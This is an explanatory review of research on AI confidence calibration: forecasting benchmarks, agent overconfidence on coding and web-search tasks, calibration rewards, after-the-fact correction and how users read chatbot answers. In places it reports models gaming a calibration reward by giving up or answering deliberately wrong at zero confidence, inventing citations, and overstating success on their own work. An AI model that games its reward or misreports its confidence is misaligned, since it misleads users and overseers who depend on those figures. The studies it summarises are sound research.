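Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the old baseline by giving its professional forecasters and the AI systems the same new questions. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. On a yes-or-no question, that lead is like giving 50.1% to the actual outcome when the other side gives 50%. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points, which is like 61% against 50%. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of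 the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the site's seasonal cup for the first time.

All these scores combine calibration with discrimination, so forecasters with equal scores may not be equally well calibrated. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, gives a more direct measure. Metaculus fitted a correction to the AI systems' yes-or-no forecasts that adjusted the probabilities without changing their order. It improved their Brier score by 0.016, which is roughly how much miscalibration had worsened it. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company still lists overconfidence among the flaws of current systems.

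Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about the future is using a general model, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts about six months behind these specialised systems. The article also describes a test from about a year earlier in which AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Requests for advice are often conditional, because the person wants to know what will happen if they do one thing rather than another.

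### Answers with many claims

Most useful replies make more than one claim. Suppose the chatbot's reply about the decongestant makes ten. Nine each have a 99% chance of being right, and the tenth, that the drug won't affect his blood pressure, has a 60% chance. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.99⁹ × 0.60 ≈ 55%. He should expect (9 × 0.99 + 0.60) / 10 ≈ 95% of the claims to be right. An honest answer to "How confident are you in this answer?" could therefore be 55% for the whole reply, 95% for the average claim, or 60% for the claim he is about to act on.

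Errors often aren't independent. A chatbot that mistakes the drug for a different one will get several claims wrong together. If claim $i$ has probability $p_i$ of being right, the most that can be said without knowing how the errors are linked is

$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_i(1-p_i)\Big)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{all right})\;\le\;\min_i p_i$$

When a reply makes ten claims and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how the errors overlap. If the claims are independent, it is about 60%.

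A confidence figure for each claim is more useful to the man because it shows him which one to check with the pharmacist. It also gives a tester ten results from one reply. But the average over claims is easy to inflate. If the chatbot added ten obvious truths, such as that decongestants relieve a blocked nose, the expected share of right claims would rise from 95% to 98%, though the doubtful claim would be no more likely to be right. Per-claim figures also miss omissions, since a reply can leave out an important warning even when every sentence in it is true.

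### Long tasks

The chances of getting each step of a long task right multiply, as they do for claims. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of twenty independent steps right, it has a 36% chance of getting them all right. But agents can notice and undo mistakes, so nobody can work out the right confidence from the steps alone. A tester has to compare the agent's estimate for the whole task with what happened.

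Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, did this with 100 programming tasks that each needed changes to about four files. Three models attempted every task. Other copies of the same model estimated the chance of success at different moments. Before the work, a copy could read the existing code but not run or change it. During the work, it saw the steps taken so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished change to the code. These are the average estimates:

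| Model | Succeeded | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | After the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Gemini 3 Pro has the widest gap after the work, 77% against 22%, and before the work its average estimate was 99%.

The models' confidence fell as they worked and rose again when a copy saw the finished change, but neither shift helped much in telling successes from failures. During the work, average confidence differed by no more than 5 points between attempts that would succeed and attempts that would fail. After the work, AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, barely better than chance. Estimates made before the work were slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, although the copy had less information. With 100 tasks that difference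 could be luck, but all three models showed it.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the reviewer judges a finished change by how plausible it looks, not by how hard the task was. In one case, the copy that had seen only the task gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, which was not knowing the exact name of a browser setting. The copy that saw the finished change found its logic sound and gave an 82% chance, but the change failed.

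Asking other models for their predictions didn't help much. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Kaddour and colleagues then told the reviewer to look for bugs instead of judging whether the change was correct. This lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at about twice the cost. On one task where the change failed, the ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs traced the new data through the program, found that a later function would leave it out, and gave the change a 25% chance.

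An instruction like this can lead the model to find real faults, which lowers its confidence mainly in bad work, or it can lower confidence in everything, which improves the calibration of any overconfident model. GPT's confidence fell almost equally on failed attempts (12 points) and successful ones (11 points), and a simple correction fitted to its ordinary estimates gave an ECE of 0.01, far better than the search for bugs. Claude's confidence fell by 16 points on failed attempts and 8 on successful ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5, so those two probably did find real faults, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure.

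Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study in which people and chatbots estimated their scores before and after several tasks, including trivia and a game of recognising drawings. People typically lowered their estimates afterwards, but Gemini raised its estimate in the drawing game from about 10 out of 20 to 14. It had recognised fewer than one drawing on average. The study's models are now old, but Kaddour and colleagues found much the same failing in newer ones.

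#### Confidence at the last step

Results are better on other long tasks, but only at the end. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) tested five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on hard questions that take long web searches. The agents stated their confidence at every step. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, but 31% of attempts eventually succeeded, so ECE was 0.46. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65% and ECE to 0.34. The agents were still very overconfident, but their AUROC had risen from 0.60 to 0.85.

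The likely reason is that agents keep changing direction. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters who taught Nobel laureates, then for both together. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55%, then rose to 85% when it opened the right man's page. The early figures were about approaches it soon dropped. On one of the three question sets, 87% of attempts included at least one change of direction, with an average of 8.5 per attempt.

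The agent's final confidence was good enough to act on. When it finished with less than 90% confidence, its answer was wrong 88% of the time, compared with 62% for all answers. Flagging answers below that threshold caught 76% of the wrong ones. These averages imply that about a third of the answers given with 90% confidence or more were also wrong. Li and colleagues got more right answers by restarting the agent when its final confidence was low than by making it stop and reconsider whenever its confidence dropped during the task.

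These search agents could judge their finished work, while the programming reviewers mostly couldn't. One difference is that the reviewers could read the code but not run it, whereas the search agents had found pages that either fitted the question or didn't. Li and colleagues also tested three models on tasks in which the agent runs commands and sees the output, and AUROC at the end was between 0.79 and 0.87. An agent's confidence probably deserves more weight when the agent has checked its work against something other than its own opinion.

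#### Training on outcomes

An agent can also learn how often it fails. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small 7-billion-parameter model attempt simulated household chores and state, at every step, its chance of eventually succeeding. During training, the model attempted each chore six times and was rewarded for estimates close to the outcome. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward.

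Hathidara points out that much of this came from learning the base rate. Average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have had a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

Training also improved discrimination somewhat. Among the early steps at which the agent was most confident, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49% before training. The agent got better at recognising from the start which chores it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same chore. In a second simulated environment, it did get better at telling such attempts apart in the first few steps.

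### Medical and legal advice

Stated confidence is least accurate on questions that need expert knowledge, as questions for a doctor or a lawyer often do. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) tested agents that could write and run programs. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the agents' stated confidence was 0.12 on short factual questions, 0.45 on graduate-level science questions and 0.66 on Humanity's Last Exam.

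Bittel cites a 2024 study in which language models answered 69% to 88% of legal queries incorrectly. A calibrated model with those error rates would have averaged no more than 31% confidence in its answers. Newer models are more accurate.

Exam results can look much better. GPT-4's internal confidence on US medical licensing questions was close to its accuracy. But an exam question contains all the facts needed to answer it, and a patient's question often doesn't. When the man asks about his decongestant, the chatbot has to assume that he takes nothing else and has no other illness. Its confidence should allow for that:

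$$\Pr(\text{right})=\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{assumptions hold})\times\Pr(\text{assumptions hold})+\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{they fail})\times\Pr(\text{they fail})$$

Suppose a chatbot's answer to a question is right 95% of the time when its assumptions hold, but one in five people who ask the question leave out something that makes its answer wrong. The chatbot is then right 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% of the time. A model that is perfectly calibrated on exam questions could still state 95% confidence here, which would be 19 points too high.

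One remedy is to separate the two kinds of doubt. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents state their confidence in the next action and, separately, how unclear the user's request was. When the request was too unclear, the agent asked a question instead of acting. Matsnev tested this in two simulated environments, one for shopping and one for household chores, and removed necessary details from half the tasks. On the chores, agents that gave two figures scored 73% higher than agents that gave a single figure, averaged across five models including GPT-5.1. The score rewards asking when a detail is missing and penalises asking when none is.

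The man therefore can't tell from a single low percentage whether the chatbot doesn't know his decongestant or doesn't know enough about him. If it doesn't know the drug, he should ask a pharmacist, but if it doesn't know enough about him, one more sentence from him might settle the matter.

### When the user disagrees

Suppose the chatbot says it is 80% sure that the tablet is safe, and the man replies, "That can't be right." How far its confidence should fall depends on whether people object to wrong answers more often than to right ones:

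$$\frac{\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{objection})}{\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid\text{objection})}=\frac{\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{objection}\mid\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{objection}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

If a chatbot is 80% confident, the odds that its answer is right are 4 to 1. If users object to 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, an objection lowers the odds to 4 to 3, and the chatbot's confidence should fall to 57%. If users object equally often to both, its confidence should stay at 80%. Repeating the same objection more firmly adds little evidence. An objection that contains a fact, such as a warning on the leaflet in the box, can justify a much larger fall.

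A model's confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as when the same answer is presented as the user's instead of the model's own. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users is also likely to concede too much when its first answer was right.

A tester can check whether a drop in confidence tracks the evidence by challenging both right and wrong answers and comparing the drops. Kaddour and colleagues came close to this test when they instructed models to look for bugs, although the instruction came from a prompt and not from a user who disagreed. GPT's confidence dropped by almost the same amount on good and bad work, so a reader could not use the drop alone to tell them apart. Claude's dropped about twice as far on bad work as on good work.

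So if the man challenges the chatbot and its "90%" becomes "75%", he should look at any reasons it gives for the change. The reviewer that dropped to 25% on the programming task also named the function that would lose the data, which a programmer could have checked in a minute.

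## Can training or later correction make stated confidence reliable?

Developers can train a chatbot to state its confidence more accurately, or they can adjust its figures afterwards. Both approaches can work well on questions like those used to develop them. They lose much of their effect on unfamiliar questions, where adjusting the figures can even make them less reliable.

### Why grading encourages guessing

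Suppose a developer trains a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The model has a 30% chance of answering the decongestant question correctly. A guess scores 0.3 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy, and would be even with a 1% chance of being right. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, since a wrong answer gets 0 whether the model called it 55% or 99% likely.

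In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that grading of this kind lets confident errors persist. In their account, pretraining produces errors even when the training text contains none. They prove that a base model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which the same model would misclassify statements if used to judge their validity. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no learnable pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

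Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but developers choose between models largely by their scores on popular tests. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten such tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors, but it ranks below o4-mini on accuracy because it gets slightly fewer questions right.

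### A penalty that matches the action threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The question names a threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model with probability $p$ of being right can expect, if it answers,

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p(1-t)-(1-p)t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

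This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering raises the expected score only above the threshold. At a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, as in AA-Omniscience. At 75% it is 3 points. For the man with the cold, who wants 99%, a wrong answer should lose as many points as 99 right answers gain.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how penalizing wrong answers could change a developer's choices. They tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and declines if they don't. With Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% and right answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for losing 10 percentage points. With a penalty of 1 point per error,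 the score rises from 0.43 to 0.52, so the same developer would adopt it.

### Replies to the incentive argument

*Incentives or Ontology? (2025)* argues that no change in grading can solve the problem, because a model can't tell when it should decline to answer. On this view, "I don't know" is just another phrase that a model learns to produce in certain contexts. The strong form of this objection conflicts with evidence that probes of a model's internal states can separate its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well.

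Training a model to decline questions when it is unsure can teach it to respond to the prompt's wording much more than to its odds of being right. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 to decline whenever its chance of being right fell below a threshold stated in the prompt, using thresholds of 50% and 90%. When tested at 30%, which should have made it more willing to answer, the model answered 17% of questions, compared with 31% at 50%. At 75% it answered 1%, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, it answered more than 90%. Training with four thresholds instead of two made the model answer less as the threshold rose, as it should, but the added sentence still undid the effect.

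Merely telling existing models about the penalty for wrong answers does little. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, with stated penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. The models almost never declined to answer, although a penalty of 100 means that a model should answer only when it is 99% sure.

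Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions declined from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than 1 percentage point. The four leading models in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues did decline more often as the threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by declining every question. These results show that a better test wouldn't improve existing models by itself, but they don't refute the incentive argument, which is about what developers select for over years.

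Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts that such thresholds would reduce false answers, but objects that they would worsen the user's experience. That worry is fair for a chatbot that often declines to answer. It applies less to one that states its confidence, because it can give its best answer, call it 60% likely, and let the user decide.

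It is also uncertain whether the grading causes the errors. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) studied invented references, which can earn high ratings from raters who don't check them. Across 900 questions about law, science and medicine, base models invented citations in 4.8% of cases and post-trained versions in 56.7%. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in most base models. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise the rate most where inventing a citation was most tempting, but it did not. Post-trained models might also invent citations because they follow instructions. Naboulsi answers the title's question "possibly, but not proven", since proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

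### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues ran an experiment of that kind for stated confidence. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes an answer and a confidence $q$, and earns

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards accuracy and the second is the Brier score with its sign reversed. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

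$$p-\big[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating $q=p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

Without the first term, the reward would favor an obviously wrong answer over an uncertain one. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so for any given answer, the model does best on average by stating its true confidence. But the model also chooses the answer, and it can choose one whose confidence is easy to state accurately. A model that is 60% sure the capital of Australia is Canberra, and says so, loses 0.24 points on average. If it answers "Paris" and states 0% confidence, it loses nothing.

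Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They supplied paragraphs with every question but removed one or both of the necessary ones in two thirds of cases, so that the model would often have good reason to be uncertain. They compared RLCR with ordinary training on a 1-or-0 reward, and tested both models on six unfamiliar question sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

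| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 1-or-0 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training with the 1-or-0 reward, the model's ECE and Brier score both equalled its error rate, which was 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the new tasks. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same results, so its stated confidence carried almost no information. RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 with nearly the same accuracy.

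Training mostly brought the model's overall level of confidence closer to its accuracy. An advisor that was right 62% of the time and stated 62% confidence in every answer would have a Brier score of about 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the trained model. The trained model's AUROC of 0.69 means it separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, which the model trained on the 1-or-0 reward did not. The trained model's ECE of 0.21 on the new tasks is still large. Damani and colleagues note that their model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

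They also asked the trained models to write out an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a figure. This lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34 for the model trained on the 1-or-0 reward. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward. Leaving out the analysis also shortened its replies from 249 tokens to 113.

Results on maths problems were similar but weaker. Expected calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 on maths and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other tasks. A variant first trained on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on other tasks was 44%, compared with 53% after ordinary training.

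Discrimination didn't improve when Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a similar reward. One possible reason is that Damani and colleagues began with a base model, whereas Qwen3-8B already tended to state one of a few high figures, which is hard to change with reinforcement learning.

A single answer with one confidence figure is also of limited use when several answers are plausible. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to lists, so that a model gives three candidate answers with a confidence for each. For one patient with a fever who was coughing up blood, a trained Qwen3-8B listed tuberculosis at 40%, and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. On a set of simulated diagnoses, these lists contained an average of 0.77 correct conditions per case, compared with 0.65 when a model trained for single answers replied three times. However,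 the first choice on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

### Rewards that a model can game

Small changes to the reward can bring the teapot back. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, study which rewards are safe. They treat a reward as two payments that depend on stated confidence, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. A safe scheme has to meet three conditions:

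- Higher confidence earns more when the answer is right and less when it is wrong.
- Stating the true probability earns the most on average.
- A model that states its true probability earns more, the likelier its answer is to be right.

The Brier score alone fails the third condition. A combined reward can fail it too if the developer gives the Brier term too much weight. With weight $k$, an honest model expects

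$$p-k\,p(1-p)=p\,\big[1-k(1-p)\big]$$

At $k=1$, the expected reward is $p^2$, as in Damani and colleagues. At $k=2$, it is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. A model with a 30% chance of being right then loses 0.12 on average by trying to answer correctly, and nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. The scheme avoids this incentive only when $k$ is 1 or less.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards to see whether gaming occurs in practice. These are its accuracies on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, where a harder question lacks more of the paragraphs it needs:

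| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 0 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier term, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier term, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier term alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a weight of 2, the model lost 16% of its right answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, which is consistent with it giving up mainly on questions it was unlikely to get right. In some replies it answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. But the effect was erratic. The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of maths problems and made no difference on another, and Tan and colleagues do not establish when models game the reward.

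The reward counts "Unknown" as a wrong answer, but a user might prefer it to a guess with a 30% chance of being right. If $p$ is the model's chance of being right and $k$ is the weight on the Brier term, the formula shows that the model does better by giving up whenever $p$ is below $1-1/k$. A heavy Brier term therefore sets an unstated threshold for answering. This is dangerous for users because the model doesn't have to give up openly. A wrong "Yes, it's safe" at 0% confidence earns the same reward as "Unknown", and a hurried reader might miss the figure.

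The calibration reward is also closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging those penalties over many thresholds always produces a reward that can't be gamed. Imagine that a model is graded at every threshold $t$ from 0 to 1, and that it answers whenever $t$ is below its stated confidence $q$. If each threshold has weight $2(1-t)$, the totals for a right and a wrong answer are

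$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-q)^2,\qquad -\int_0^q 2(1-t)\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=-q^2$$

which are the payments in RLCR. The weights show a weakness that matters to the man with the cold. Thresholds above 90% carry only 1% of the total weight, so a model that states 99% when its true chance is 90% loses just 0.008 points. His decision depends on exactly that difference.

RLCR penalises overstated and understated confidence equally when the errors are the same size, but a developer can choose to penalise one more than the other. Tan and colleagues designed schemes that do this, and in tests on three small models, confidence mostly shifted in the intended direction. Caution could also lower accuracy. Under their most cautious scheme, accuracy on the easier problems in one maths set was 33%, compared with 53% under the 1-or-0 reward.

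The exact formula of the calibration reward may matter less for discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Hathidara compared six calibration rewards for an agent in a simulated shop. The AUROC of the agent's confidence was between 0.82 and 0.88 with each of them, and 0.56 with no calibration reward. But a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the reply reached 0.80 on similar data, so much of that AUROC may have come from the agent's position in the task.

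### Correcting the figures afterwards

A company that can't retrain a model can still adjust its figures, using a record of past answers that someone has marked. The simplest method is *temperature scaling*, which changes every probability by the same rule:

$$p'=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is a single number chosen to give the best log score on the marked answers. At $T=2.5$, the value that largely corrected the calibration of Anthropic's early RLHF model, 90% confidence becomes 71% and 60% becomes 54%.

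Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence using a single number, is enough when the model is overconfident in a consistent way. Moon found that preference training raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions in all four families of open models, by 9 points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. With temperature scaling, the models had about the same calibration error before and after that training.

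Temperature scaling can't move a figure across 50%, however. If a model's "60%" answers are right 40% of the time, no temperature will bring them down to 40%. A fitted map can, because it replaces each stated figure with the accuracy observed at that figure. The usual version, *isotonic regression*, also requires that the corrected figure never falls as the stated one rises, and merges neighbouring levels if the record disagrees. Suppose the record holds 1,000 answers:

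| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Corrected confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| 90% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 70% | 200 | 80 | 40% |

The advisor's ECE is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.165 before correction and 0 afterwards. Its AUROC is 0.75 both times, because the correction doesn't change the order of the answers. Someone with time to check 200 answers would pick the same 200 either way and find the same 120 errors. The map helps a user decide whether to act on a given answer, but it can't separate the 50 errors at 99% from the 450 right answers at the same confidence. Gemma 3 4B stated almost the same confidence on nearly every trivia answer, and for a model like that the mapped number would be uninformative too.

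#### When the questions change

A calibration map records how often a model was right on a particular mix of questions. If a model's "90%" answers are right nine times in ten overall but only seven times in ten on drug combinations, a map fitted on all its answers leaves 90% unchanged. The correction therefore doesn't help a pharmacy that uses the model only for drug combinations.

A correction fitted to one test can also adjust confidence in the wrong direction on another. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on ConfidenceBench, so a correction fitted there would raise its stated confidence, which was already far too high on Humanity's Last Exam. A new version of a model causes the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4 was far more confident than Sonnet 3.7 when judging supplied answers, so a correction fitted to Sonnet 3.7 would have been useless for Sonnet 4.

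Moon tested how well a correction fitted on one set of questions works on another. The test took P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, and corrected it with isotonic regression. A program outside the model then gave the answer only when the corrected probability exceeded a threshold. When the correction was fitted on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia, and applied to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the program at a 75% threshold did worse than declining every question. When the correction was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too cautious, which is a safer mistake, and the program at a 50% threshold did better than offering the model the option to abstain.

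The record also has to be big enough. In Moon's test on OLMo 3 at the 75% threshold, a map fitted on 100 marked answers still did worse than declining every question. With 200 answers it did slightly better, and with 2,540 it improved only a little more.

Even on familiar questions, a program with a strict confidence threshold answers few of them. With maps fitted on questions from the same source, Moon's program answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The models were small and got only about half the questions right when they had to answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues applied a similar outside rule to uncorrected stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam. With penalties of 10 points or more, the rule improved the scores of all ten models, but they still did worse than the zero they would have scored by declining every question.

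### Comparing the methods

More elaborate corrections look at the answer as well as the figure. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to read each question and answer and predict whether the answer was right. They also fitted a probe to the first model's activations. Both corrected the model trained on the 1-or-0 reward, so their results on HotpotQA and the six new tasks compare directly with RLCR:

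| Method | Access needed | Cost | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Probe | The model's activations | Very low | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Second model | The replies, and marked answers | Training and running another model | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | The model itself, and marked answers | Reinforcement learning; longer replies if the model analyses its uncertainty | 0.03 | 0.21 |

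On new tasks, the model trained with the calibration reward did slightly better than the second model on calibration error (ECE) and better by a wider margin on AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.68 against 0.58). On maths problems, the kind the second model was trained on, that model had the higher AUROC, at 0.78 against 0.67 for plain RLCR.

Temperature scaling and fitted maps aren't in the table because Damani and colleagues didn't test them. Both need almost no extra computation per reply. A fitted map requires only the stated figures and a record of marked answers, so a hospital or a pharmacy chain could make one for a commercial chatbot, whereas steering a model's activations requires an open model. A fitted map is probably the best option for an organisation that asks one kind of question thousands of times, as long as it keeps marking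 new answers and refits the map when the model changes. The man with the cold has no record of marked answers, so his only available correction is to have the answer rated in a new conversation, which removes only part of the overconfidence.

### What laboratories have disclosed

Developers have said little about whether they use any of these methods. Kalai and two of his three co-authors worked at OpenAI, and their 2026 paper reports that the company ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. The ranking has no numbers, so the penalty for a wrong answer could be 0.01 points or 99 points, which correspond to action thresholds of 1% and 99%. GPT-5-mini readily declines questions that o4-mini would have guessed at, which shows that OpenAI's models can change in this respect, but the paper doesn't explain what in the training caused the change.

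The trials of calibration rewards by Damani, Tan, Puri and Hathidara came from universities, a Singapore research agency and the software company SAP, and used models with at most 14 billion parameters. The public reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed contain no calibration figures, so a user who reads "90% sure" can't find out whether the developer rewarded the model for honest confidence figures, corrected them afterwards, or did neither.

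## Can users tell when an answer is likely to be wrong, and do they get better at it?

Most people are poor at judging whether a chatbot's answer is right by reading it. In an experiment with 301 people, participants did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated the two fairly well. People can quickly learn to correct for a misleading confidence figure if they find out after each answer whether it was right. Without that feedback, which is probably missing from most real advice, experience seems to help very little.

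### What readers get from an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues showed each participant 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Participants never saw the model's internal confidence, which the researchers took from its token probabilities.

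The models' internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o mini, where chance is 0.5. The 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUROC of 0.59 or 0.60.

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. For GPT-3.5, readers' expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.26, against 0.10 for the model's internal confidence. The choice of questions may explain part of this. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of internal confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a larger trivia sample, and someone used to that accuracy would expect too much here. But harder questions don't explain why readers couldn't rank the answers by how likely they were to be right, so the low AUROC is the more informative result.

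Knowing the subject didn't clearly help either. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% had an AUROC of 0.600 on GPT-3.5's answers, and the rest had 0.579, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One reason may be how models produce explanations. In this experiment, the prompt supplied the answer and asked the model to explain it. Steyvers and colleagues conjecture that a model committed to an answer writes whatever text best fits it, which makes the explanation sound assertive. Such an explanation can be persuasive even when the answer is wrong. Chatbots also don't usually add a warning on their own, according to UC Irvine's (2025) account of the study.

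### Longer answers and surer words

Steyvers and colleagues showed another 179 participants explanations that varied in stated confidence and length. Each began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and was either full, short, or just that opening statement with no reasons. For GPT-3.5, the full explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the bare statements had about 9.

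Surer wording and longer answers both made participants more confident. But a hundred words of reasoning didn't help them spot errors, with an average AUROC of 0.54 for the full explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements. Participants may have used length as a shortcut, as people also do with human writing.

Both AUROC figures are low partly because the wording was unrelated to the model's internal confidence, so readers were as likely to see "I am sure" on a low-confidence answer as on a high-confidence one. To see what would happen if the wording did match, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where it happened to. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" when internal confidence was 65% or lower, "sure" when it was above 75%, and "somewhat sure" in between.

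| Model | AUROC, internal confidence | AUROC, users, ordinary wording | AUROC, users, matched wording | ECE, internal confidence | ECE, users, ordinary wording | ECE, users, matched wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
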